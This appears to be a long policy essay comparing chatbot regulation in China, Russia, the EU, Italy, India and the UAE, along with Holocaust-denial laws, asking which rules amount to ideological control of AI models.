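The group of risks named after socialist values includes pornography and terrorism, which most countries restrict, so it is less doctrinal than it sounds. The restrictions on three of its eight risks directly protect the political order. These risks are inciting subversion, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. Two others, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, can be political depending on who applies them.

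A company that wants to launch a general chatbot first checks its training data. It samples each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and must exclude the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. After collection, it samples again and then filters what remains. It may use foreign data, but only in a reasonable mix with domestic data.

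The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates every week, and three banks of test questions, which it updates every month. One bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the last has at least 500 that it must not refuse. Staff then draw random samples and check the results against these pass marks:

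| What people check | Sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of forbidden content | 160 |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

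Software repeats the first two checks. It covers at least a tenth of the training data, with a higher pass mark of 98%, and another 1,000 answers. Under the 2024 document, the company could assess itself or hire an outside firm. If it assessed itself, the people responsible for the company, the overall assessment and its legal part all had to sign the report.

After launch, the company must employ people to monitor answers and keep up with national policy. It must also handle complaints, cut off users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and test again after important updates. The 2024 document set the cut-off at three such entries in a row or five in a day. The national standard lets each company choose its own number, as long as it tells users.

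#### How much of the test is political

Each risk in the socialist values group needs at least 50 of the 2,000 general questions, so the three that protect the political order need at least 150, or 7.5%. If the bank contains only these minimums, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 75 political questions. Since a company may fail 100 questions, its model could give a forbidden answer to every political question and still pass if it failed no more than about 25 others.

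The refusal test is much stricter. Of the 500 questions that the model must refuse, at least 20 must cover each of the same three political risks, for a total of at least 60, or 12%. A sample of 300 would contain about 36 of these political questions, and the model may answer only 15 of the 300, so a model that answered all the political ones would fail. These are minimums, and a cautious company may well include more.

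A company cannot pass by making its chatbot silent about politics either. The questions a model must not refuse have to cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Those who defend the rule as cultural adaptation can point to this list, because people reasonably expect a chatbot to know their own country. The rule also helps keep frightened companies from blocking far more than the law requires, a known side effect of harsh penalties.

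But the content rules also apply to those answers, so a model must discuss Chinese history without harming the national image. That is difficult with, for instance, the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people after the Communist Party forced farmers into communes. The standard's list of risks contains no exception for true statements, so the safest way to pass is to answer such questions with something close to the official account. Combined with the limit on refusals, a rule that protects the state can therefore lead models to affirm its doctrine, although nothing in the standard tells them to praise anyone. The 2024 document went a little further and told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content, an instruction missing from the corresponding part of the national standard.

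Under the standard, companies should also bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This could mean that a chatbot should not tell patients that vaccines are poison. It could also mean that a chatbot should repeat what the official media treat as settled.

Companies write their own test questions, so the standard does not show which answers a particular model had to give. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. If those batches are typical, political questions make up a considerably larger share of the official test than the standard's minimums suggest.

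### More than 1,200 services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had only needed to register with the local branch of the regulator, because they run on a model that someone else has already filed. Every product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

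These figures count services, not models or companies, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services, and models that never reach the public don't have to be filed.

The register is growing faster. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 national filings for 2025, or about 37 a month, and a total of 748 at the end of that year. The rate rose to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Foreign companies can also complete the filing. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary did so for its phone assistant, Apple Intelligence, on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026), and the Chinese version will also use Alibaba's Qwen model.

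The size of the register makes it hard to argue that the filing duty mainly serves to keep chatbots from the public. It is much less informative about ideological control. The CAC announces how many services passed, but not how many it rejected or what it asked companies to change. Even if every applicant passed, the test could have a large effect, because companies know the pass marks in advance and train their models to meet them.

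### Whom the authorities have punished

The best-known criminal case against a user began in April 2023, when police in Pingliang, a city in the north-western province of Gansu, found an online article falsely claiming that a train had killed nine workers. They traced it to a man surnamed Hong, who had used ChatGPT to rewrite old news stories and spread the new versions through a network of accounts to earn money from clicks. In May the police announced that Hong was suspected of picking quarrels and provoking trouble, and that they had taken "criminal compulsory measures" against him, a term that covers detention and bail.

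The most serious case against developers concerns pornography. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. Both appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai heard the case in January 2026 but adjourned without a ruling. Much of the argument is about whether developers are to blame for sexual text that a model writes in private conversations with paying adults. The case shows that developers can go to prison without first defying a regulator's order, because the obscenity law applies to them directly.

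Other cases ended with administrative measures. Mondaq reports that in July 2024, regulators in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that had offered generative AI without a security assessment or filing, and ordered them to stop. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator summoned AI companion apps, including Zhumengdao, over vulgar content and told them to correct it and to protect minors better. Mondaq does not mention fines in either case.

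| Case | Who | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gansu, 2023 | User | False news | Criminal compulsory measures |
| Chongqing, 2024 | Providers | No assessment or filing | Order to stop the service |
| Zhumengdao, 2025 | Provider | Vulgar content | Summons and order to correct |
| Alien Chat, 2025 | Developers | Obscenity | Four years and 18 months in prison, under appeal |

Of the four cases, two concern obscene or vulgar content, one concerns false news and one concerns missing paperwork. None concerns fraud or political doctrine. The pattern is similar in the civil courts, where Mondaq finds that recent AI lawsuits were mostly about copyright and people's rights over their own face and voice.

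Four cases are too few to show that China rarely punishes AI users or companies over doctrine. If half of all enforcement cases concerned doctrine, a random sample of four would include none about doctrine roughly 6% of the time. If a quarter did, that figure would be about 32%. The authorities also decide which cases to publicise, so these four are not a random sample.

Most enforcement happens in bulk, and the totals are not broken down by subject. By June 2025, large platforms under Shanghai's regulator had removed or blocked over 820,000 items, acted against 1,400 accounts and taken 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq. A national campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items in its first phase, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The published targets of a similar campaign in 2025 were unfiled models,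 rumours, pornography, impersonation, fake accounts and harm to minors. Political doctrine was not a separate target, although officials can classify an unwelcome political claim as a rumour.

Public cases about doctrine would probably be rare even in a state that cares a great deal about it, because the filing test removes most forbidden political answers before launch and companies deal with the rest themselves. Guidance from September 2025 ranks serious violations of the Core Socialist Values alongside large data leaks. According to Mondaq, a provider must report such violations to the authorities at once if they happen five times in a day, affect more than 10,000 users or could have a bad social effect. A chatbot answer that insulted the Party would therefore normally lead to a report and a correction, and the public might never hear of it.

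This makes the prosecutions weak evidence for or against ideological control. Many countries that impose no official doctrine would also prosecute someone for selling illegal pornography or for inventing a disaster that causes panic, so these cases, including the Alien Chat sentences, are little evidence of ideological control. But the absence of doctrinal prosecutions doesn't rule out such control, because a state whose chatbots already avoided doctrinal subjects would also have no such prosecutions.

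### Is approval before launch a better sign?

If political screening happens mostly before launch, the filing duty might be a better sign of ideological control than punishment. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests that a company only notifies the state, but in practice the duty works like a licence, as the case of the two Chongqing websites shows. Like any rule aimed at providers, it also affects every user.

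But states require approval for many things that have nothing to do with doctrine, including medicines and aircraft. China's filing requirement also predates its chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, search results or products people see. Those rules took effect in March 2022 and required a filing and a security assessment for algorithms with the power to influence public opinion.

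#### India's two-week permission rule

An approval requirement by itself is weak evidence of ideological control, as India's experience shows. On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory asking companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and within days a minister explained that the advisory was meant for large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to warn users that a model's answers might be unreliable.

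Requiring approval before launch is not a reliable marker of ideological control, since by that measure India would have started and stopped practising it within two weeks. The advisory mentioned reliability, bias and the integrity of elections, which suggested a concern with quality. But a week earlier the same minister had publicly rebuked Google over its chatbot Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, so the timing suggested a political motive. The ministry never published a test, so nobody can say whether officials would have examined error rates or answers about Modi.

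#### The European Union's duties on large models

The EU's AI Act lets providers launch general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, without prior approval. All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Zou and Zhang note that stricter duties apply to especially capable models that pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

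Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. Even €15 million is more than ten times the largest fine in China's Cybersecurity Law. Measuring coercion by the size of fines would rank the EU above China, though the AI Act has no prison sentences.

The two systems differ more in what they examine. The act defines systemic risk by harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The accompanying code of practice lists four: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. "Society as a whole" and "harmful manipulation" are vague enough for a future Commission to misuse. But nothing in the act protects the EU's image or political system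 from criticism, and a model can generate text that calls for abolishing the Commission without breaking these rules.

#### Viewpoints or risks

One way to tell whether a rule tests for viewpoints or risks is to change the target of a statement and see whether the result changes. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whichever government they might be used against, and a leaked home address harms the person who lives there whatever their politics, so a rule against either tests for risks. If a model may direct harsh but accurate criticism at France but not at China, the rule tests for viewpoints.

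Most of China's 31 risks, including discrimination, copyright, privacy, obscenity and bad medical advice, would still apply after this change of target. The ban on harming the national image would not, because it protects one country's reputation. The ban on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system would not either, at least as Chinese courts have interpreted such language since long before chatbots existed. The filing test therefore combines an ordinary safety check with an examination of political views, and a company must pass both to get its filing number.

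The evidence for ideological control comes from a few lines in the list of risks. The filing duty alone would not show it, since a state could require the same filing, with the same pass marks and the same threat of closure, only to address the other risks. How much those lines matter in practice depends on the questions officials ask each model and the answers they accept, and the CAC publishes neither.

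## Does it matter whether people can use another model?

China's filing test matters more because people there cannot easily use a chatbot that hasn't been through it. Suppose a reader in Shanghai dislikes a filed chatbot's account of the famine of 1959 to 1961. If she can open an unrestricted chatbot on the same phone, she can use that instead. But if the state blocks every other chatbot, the same answer from the filed one limits what she can find out.

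Because of this difference, the lack of an unlocalized alternative may be a sign of control. The main objection is that most people keep whatever product they start with, so a lawful alternative may change little.

### Exit and its limits

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a company, organisation or state serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Criminal penalties for speech make complaining dangerous, but exit can be safer because someone who switches chatbots doesn't have to tell anyone why.

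Letting people use another model also restores some of the evidence about their preferences that penalties destroy. People who fear punishment may tell a pollster that they like the official chatbot, but they have less reason to pretend when they choose an app in private. If an unrestricted model were free, safe and just as easy to open, and 95% of people still chose the localized one, the government would have fairly good evidence that the localized model suited them.

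Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. When Nigeria's railways ran badly, the customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to lorries. The railways lost their loudest critics, and the lost income mattered little because they had public money. He noted too that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A government might tolerate an uncensored chatbot for similar reasons, if only a small, troublesome minority used it.

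The best evidence on how many people switch to an alternative comes from China's internet. The political scientist Molly Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that much Chinese censorship works through "friction", which puts people off by making information take a little more time, money or effort to reach. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country, can reach many blocked foreign sites. Yet only about 5% of the urban residents in her 2015 survey said they used one to get round the blocks. Most of the others saw no need or didn't know how, and few mentioned fear of the law.

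In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave free VPN access to university students in Beijing and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Some students also received quizzes with rewards for answers they could find in foreign news reports. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and their knowledge and political opinions changed substantially.

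The first result supports the objection, since access alone did very little. The second shows why the alternative still matters, because the students had ignored foreign news out of unfamiliarity, and a few months of practice created lasting demand. So a government can't assume that everyone who stays with the localized chatbot is satisfied with it. For my 95% example to work, the people in it would need to have tried both chatbots.

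People react differently when a state takes away something they already use. William Hobbs and Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that China's block on Instagram in 2014 led millions of users to get VPNs. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier, and began reading about politics. A block therefore meets less resistance if it comes before people form a habit, as it did for most Chinese chatbot users.

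### Four reasons why an alternative is missing

A user who can't open a foreign chatbot sees much the same failure whoever caused it, but the causes differ greatly as evidence about the state.

| Why there is no unlocalized alternative | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state blocks it | The government | China's exclusion of unfiled foreign chatbots |
| The provider withholds it | The company, sometimes under pressure from its own government | Claude in Russia |
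| Nobody has built a good model for the language | Developers and funders | A language with few speakers and little text online |
| The model is available, but adapted to local law | The company, following the state's law | ChatGPT as planned for the United Arab Emirates |

Only a block is a direct act of the state. When a provider adapts its model, the state acts through the company, and the evidence is the law that the company follows. A company's refusal to serve a country is evidence about the company, and the lack of a model for a small language mostly reflects the size of the market. Counting all these countries together would weaken a possibly useful marker by including cases in which the local government had done nothing.

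#### China: a block and a refusal at once

Article 20 of the Interim Measures gives China a legal basis for blocking foreign AI. If a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese law or the measures, the CAC must notify other authorities, which then use technical or other means to deal with it. The article doesn't ban foreign companies, and Apple's filing shows that they can enter, but in effect it excludes models that haven't been adapted to Chinese rules. The measures include the list of forbidden content, so a chatbot that freely criticises one-party rule breaks them wherever its developer is based.

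The exclusion began before the measures took effect in August 2023. In February, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, two of China's largest technology companies, not to offer access to ChatGPT. Shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such apps needed a licence. In an August report for the news agency AFP, Teng described ChatGPT as banned in China.

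The law treats people who sell access more harshly than people who use it. Under rules from the 1990s, police can warn someone who connects abroad through an unauthorised channel or fine them up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100). A court in Guangxi, in southern China, sentenced a VPN seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years in prison in 2017. Under the Interim Measures, anyone who resells a foreign model to the mainland public counts as a provider and must complete the filing process, even if they only relay questions and answers. Targeting sellers fits Roberts's account of friction, because it makes access harder for everybody without the state having to prosecute many users.

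American companies refuse Chinese users as well. Ivan Kopylov of the Russian AI vendor MWS AI said that the companies bar access to ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from Russia, China and several other countries, but don't always enforce this carefully (Верпета, October 2026, *В МWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*).

ChatGPT is therefore absent from China both because Beijing blocks it and because OpenAI refuses to serve the country. Either would be enough to keep it out, so Beijing is not solely responsible. But the block is still evidence of what Beijing wants, because Beijing adopted a rule that would exclude the unlocalized version even if OpenAI offered it.

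#### Russia: a dropped ban and a values test

In March 2026, Russia's digital ministry proposed a law that would have let the authorities prohibit or restrict "cross-border AI technologies", a term the draft introduced, according to Холод's *ChatGPT захотели запретить в России* (2026). A lawyer at MWS AI took the term to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which send users' questions to servers abroad. He thought companies could still run Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek on their own computers, and noted that the draft did not specify when the authorities could impose a ban.

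The ministry gave both kinds of reasons. It wanted to protect citizens from hidden manipulation and discriminatory algorithms, and the authorities also considered alignment with traditional moral values essential to national security, according to B1 TV's *Rusia vrea să interzică instrumentele IA străine precum ChatGPT*, which cites Reuters. The draft would have had little direct effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which already refused Russian users. Мінфін's *В росії готують заборону на ChatGPT та Gemini* (2026) predicted that it would affect Russian resellers and Telegram bots that quietly pass questions to Western models.

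Russia dropped the ban. *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026), published in Izvestia in June, reported that companies would remain free to choose their technology. Foreign systems already used in sensitive fields could stay until 2032 if their data remained in Russia. President Putin signed the law in July. According to Klerk.ru's *Законодательное регулирование ИИ* (2026), it does not ban foreign models or contain any penalties, but it lets the government choose fields in which organisations may use only "sovereign" or "national" models. Sovereign models are entirely Russian, while national models may build on foreign open models as long as a Russian company creates and trains them in Russia.

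Draft regulations from November 2026 would make developers pass an examination to obtain either status. Kommersant's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) reports that an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would check models against the law and "traditional values", and the security agencies would then have to agree. The ministry's own summary, in CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026), describes this as a check for "cultural context".

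"Cultural context" sounds like localization, but "traditional values" have an official definition in a decree that Putin signed in 2022, which includes patriotism and service to the Fatherland. The prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had argued some years earlier that the Russian chatbot GigaChat and ChatGPT hold different pictures of the world and of what is good and bad, as Бикбов (2026) recalls in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой*. The examination's questions would show whether it is closer to a test of localization or of these officially defined values. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027. For now, a model that fails loses state support and access to government data, but ordinary Russians may still use it. In any field that the government reserves for approved models, the examination would also decide which models people can use at all.

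A brief failure in September shows how observers can sometimes tell a state's block from a company's refusal. From 6 September, users in 27 Russian regions complained that they couldn't reach ChatGPT, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). Staff at the technology site Comss tested the connection from five places in Russia, and each time it broke while the user's device and ChatGPT's site were still setting up encryption, before any request reached OpenAI. Until then OpenAI had turned away Russian addresses, so BAQ.KZ's *Доступ к ChatGPT начали блокировать в России* suggested that somebody inside Russia was now filtering the traffic. The Russian regulator had announced no block, and BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that access returned after several hours. The failure could have been a rehearsal for a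 block or a mistake.

In mid-November 2026, the American company Anthropic changed its rules so that organisations registered in Russia could not use Claude, even from a country it serves. CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports an estimate by MWS AI that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had problems. The headline overstates the loss, since the figure includes accounts that only had to confirm their owner's identity, though fewer than 5% of people asked to do so succeeded. MWS AI also sells AI in Russia and benefits if foreign products seem unreliable. Even if the true figure is much lower, Anthropic's decision probably took Claude away from more Russians than anything in the July law did, but that is not evidence of whether Moscow practises ideological control.

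#### Italy: a block over data protection

Democracies also remove chatbots. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it about four weeks later, after explaining how it used people's data, adding an age check, and giving people a way to object to that use.

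In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the companies behind DeepSeek. It had asked what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which the Garante found wholly unsatisfactory.

Neither order depended on what the chatbots said about politics. OpenAI could return without changing any of ChatGPT's answers about the Italian government, and the Garante applied the same body of law to an American company and a Chinese one. Countries are better compared by what a company would have to change to return than by whether they have ever blocked a foreign chatbot, which would group Italy with China. In Italy the required changes concerned data handling, while in China they would include the chatbot's answers. A Turkish court's 2025 order falls between these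 cases because it blocked certain Grok posts for their content but left the chatbot available.

The Italian block also let researchers see how people respond to losing a chatbot. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. As with Instagram in China, people made the effort because they already wanted the product, though programmers are unusually well equipped to get around a block.

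### A chatbot for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) may become a test of a localized model that exists alongside an alternative. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was working on a special ChatGPT with G42, an AI company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model (adjust it after its main training) to speak the local dialect of Arabic, rather than pay to retrain it. The new version might also have content restrictions.

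In the report, OpenAI officials said that the special version was for the UAE government to use, but the claim about politics comes from one unnamed person who had worked on the project. That person said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This describes a customer's wish in February 2026, when the details were still open, and doesn't show that OpenAI had agreed to it. Such a wish is plausible, since Computer Weekly notes that Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, ranks the UAE among the worst countries for political rights and civil liberties.

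If only officials use the special version, the arrangement resembles the American purchasing rules on "woke AI", in which a government sets terms for a product it buys. The public would keep the global ChatGPT as an alternative to the monarchy's political line, but OpenAI planned to adapt that version to Emirati law too. Using a VPN to reach a freer version is risky, because a 2021 Emirati law punishes people who disguise their internet address to commit a crime, and forbidden speech can be a crime.

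The arrangement would become more worrying if the monarchy's special version spread to schools, public services or new phones. Most people would then encounter that version first, and evidence from China suggests that many would keep using it even if the other version remained legal.

### Can disclosure replace an alternative?

OpenAI published its own rules for localization on the same day as Semafor's report. Some apply to every use of its models, including models it builds with governments. OpenAI promises not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

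Two other promises matter more here. Localization may change language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

OpenAI makes these two promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so a version that G42 ran for the Emirati government might fall outside them. The general rule against manipulation would still apply, but it is vaguer, and a government could deny that a respectful account of its ruler manipulates anyone. OpenAI also set these commitments itself and can revise them.

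Even if OpenAI means to keep its two promises, they can conflict with local law. If a law forbids chatbots to mention a massacre, ChatGPT can obey it and still disclose that it has left something out. But if the law requires ChatGPT to call the massacre a lawful police operation, OpenAI would have to break its promise about facts, break the law or leave the country. The promises are therefore much easier to keep where a state censors to protect itself than where it demands affirmation of its doctrine.

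A notice helps a user who can't use another model, because she at least learns that the answer is incomplete and which law is responsible, so she won't mistake silence for the absence of a problem. She still lacks the information, though, and if complaining is a crime, she can do little with the notice safely. If she can use another model, the same notice might give her the push to look elsewhere that Chen and Yang's students needed.

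When Google opened google.cn, its censored search engine for China, in 2006, it told users when it had removed results and kept an uncensored Chinese-language version of google.com running. The notices were honest, but Google couldn't guarantee access to the alternative, which was often slow or unreachable from the mainland because of Chinese filtering. Google stopped censoring its results in 2010 and moved the service to Hong Kong.

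A state that wants to impose a doctrine also has a reason to dislike notices that tell users when content has been restricted. Roberts found that Chinese social media users who noticed the censorship of their own posts often kept writing about the subject and complained about the censors. If a government allows a chatbot to tell users which law made it shorten an answer, that is some evidence against ideological control. It is harder for a government that bans such notices to claim that it only enforces values its citizens share, since people who agree with a restriction are unlikely to mind hearing about it.

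### Models that people can download

Once someone has copied a model to a laptop, a government can't switch it off the way it can block a website. For this reason, Albergotti expects states to find AI harder to control than social media, particularly as open models become small enough for phones and dissidents share their own versions. The Interim Measures cover services for the public, so they also don't apply to a person who runs a model at home.

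To use a downloaded model, a person has to know that suitable models exist, find a trustworthy copy and own a machine that can run it. Models that fit on a phone contain less knowledge than the ones behind commercial chatbots, and they can't look up this week's news without a connection. Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, has been unreachable in China without a VPN since 2023. The open models that are easiest to get there are Chinese, and some, such as R1, have political restrictions in their weights. Skilled users can remove these restrictions or find a copy with them already removed, but they are probably much the same people who already use VPNs.

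The effect is larger when companies download the models, because a single firm can offer an open model to thousands of customers. More than half of the Russian firms in contact with MWS AI plan to use Chinese open models more within three months, according to CNews. For a Russian user, such a model can count as an unlocalized alternative, since its developers trained it to satisfy Beijing's rules rather than Moscow's. It may still refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A Russian user could check whether it gives a franker account of the war in Ukraine than GigaChat does by asking both, as long as both remain available.

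## What do laws against Holocaust denial show?

People in Germany can use foreign chatbots that no official has tested for political views, but they can go to prison for publicly denying the Holocaust. France also punishes denial, and French investigators are examining whether posts about Auschwitz by xAI's chatbot Grok broke the law. If prison terms for historical speech were good evidence of ideological control, we would have to suspect both countries of it.

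Laws against Holocaust denial are a harder test of criminal penalties as a marker of ideological control than criminal defamation laws are. They make it a crime to express one view of one historical event, whereas defamation laws protect anyone's reputation, whatever the politics of the people involved.

### The German and French offences

Section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to approve of, deny or play down an act of genocide committed under Nazi rule. The person must do so publicly or at a meeting, in a way that could disturb the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, though a court can impose a fine instead, according to *Strafrechtliche Grenzen im Meinungsstreit* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. An article in *JUSTICE* (2026), a journal for Jewish lawyers, gives typical examples, such as the claim that Auschwitz was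 a labour camp and not an extermination camp.

The word "publicly" matters for chatbots. Grok posts many of its replies on the social network X, where anyone can read them, but an answer in a private chat reaches only one user. Another paragraph of section 130 sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for making such content available to the public. A prosecutor could argue that a service does this if it gives the same denial to everyone who asks. The section also exempts purposes such as research, teaching and reporting, so a chatbot can explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong.

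In October 2022, parliament added section 130(5), which covers other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It is narrower than the ban on Holocaust denial because the playing down must be gross, and the statement must be capable of inciting hatred or violence as well as disturbing the peace. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

The push for this extension came from the European Commission, which had opened proceedings against Germany for failing to fully carry out an EU decision on racism (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *§ 130 Abs. 5 StGB n.F. und die Meinungsfreiheit*, 2022). The Bundestag's legal committee inserted the new offence into a bill about the criminal records register, and parliament passed it the next day. The committee said the change only clarified existing law, but critics disagreed. Kubiciel (2022), in *Welcher Skandal?*, notes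 that newspapers and commentators called it a scandal.

France's Gayssot Act of 1990 added Article 24 bis to the country's press law. The article sets a penalty of up to one year in prison and a fine of €45,000 for publicly contesting the Nazi crimes against humanity tried at Nuremberg. France extended the article to other atrocities in 2017.

| Offence | Crimes it covers | Further condition | Longest prison term |
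|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 130(3) | Nazi genocide | Capable of disturbing the public peace | 5 years |
| Germany, section 130(5) | Other genocides, crimes against humanity, war crimes | Capable of inciting hatred or violence and of disturbing the peace | 3 years |
| France, Article 24 bis, original part | Nazi crimes against humanity, as defined at Nuremberg | The perpetrators belonged to an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, or a court convicted them | 1 year |
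| France, Article 24 bis, 2017 extension | Other genocides, crimes against humanity, war crimes, enslavement | A French or international court has convicted someone of the crime | 1 year |

French law ties the offence to court judgments, which limits what politicians can do with it. In 2012, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying genocides that the French parliament had recognised, including the Ottoman killing of the Armenians. The Council held that parliament may not declare a crime to be historical fact and then punish people for disputing it. In 2016, it upheld the Gayssot Act. Germany could have required a court judgment when it extended its law in 2022 but chose not to, so a German judge may have to decide whether a recent massacre was a genocide before deciding whether someone has unlawfully denied it.

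### Why German courts treat denial as a false statement of fact

Before 1994, German prosecutors had to rely on general laws against insult and incitement. In March 1994, the country's highest criminal court ruled in the case of Günter Deckert, leader of the far-right National Democratic Party. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the court found it "too much of a generalization" to say that he had incited racial hatred merely by spreading the view that the mass murder at Auschwitz never happened. Parliament added section 130(3) later that year. *Corona-Kritiker auf Abwegen* (2025), a German case note, describes the section as meant to close a gap in the criminal law.

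Between the Deckert ruling and the new law, the Federal Constitutional Court (1994) ruled on a meeting to which the NPD had invited David Irving, a British writer who denied the Holocaust. The authorities had allowed the meeting on condition that the organisers prevented anyone from denying or questioning the persecution of the Jews. The court upheld the condition in its *Auschwitz lie* decision.

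The court's argument distinguishes opinions from factual claims. The German constitution protects opinions, sensible or foolish, because nobody can prove them true or false. It protects factual claims only because people need facts to form opinions. A claim that the speaker knows to be false, or that others have already proved false, doesn't help people form opinions, so the constitution does not protect it. The court put denial of the persecution in this category, citing eyewitness reports, documents, criminal trials and the work of historians.

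The Federal Constitutional Court had reached a different result three months earlier, in *Book about war guilt* (1994). The book in that case, *Truth for Germany*, argued that Germany's enemies had forced the Second World War on it. The court thought this historically dubious, but ruled that the constitution protected it because a claim about guilt is a complex judgment that cannot be reduced to a factual claim.

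The NPD could still argue that its speakers would use the denial to support an opinion, namely that other countries could blackmail Germany over its past. The court accepted that the constitution would then protect the whole statement, but not absolutely. A judge has to weigh the statement against the honour of Jews living in Germany, for whom recognition of the persecution is part of their dignity. A proven falsehood carries little weight in that balancing.

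This reasoning is persuasive for the Holocaust because the evidence is overwhelming and historians are free to examine it. It would be dangerous where courts follow the government. China's rules also forbid "fake and harmful information", and a Chinese court could use much the same words to declare the official account of the 1959 to 1961 famine proven. How far a ban on proven falsehoods can be trusted therefore depends on the institutions that decide what has been proved.

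The court also warned against demanding truth so strictly that fear of punishment stops people from making lawful statements. With chatbots, this risk is called collateral censorship, when a company suppresses more speech than the law forbids because it is punished only for leaving too much up. A provider that fears punishment could make its model refuse every question about the camps, which would most hurt people who want to learn about the Holocaust.

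### An exception for one opinion

Bans on lies about facts are easier to justify than bans on opinions. Section 130(4) of the German Criminal Code, which parliament added in 2005, punishes people who approve of, glorify or justify Nazi tyranny in a way that violates the dignity of its victims and disturbs the public peace. Approval is an opinion, so this law can't be justified by arguing that the banned statements are proven false.

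A lawyer had registered annual marches to commemorate Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess in Wunsiedel, the Bavarian town where Hess was buried. The authorities banned the 2005 march because they expected it to break section 130(4). The lawyer argued that the section unlawfully targeted a single political tendency, since it covered Nazi tyranny but not, for instance, communist tyranny.

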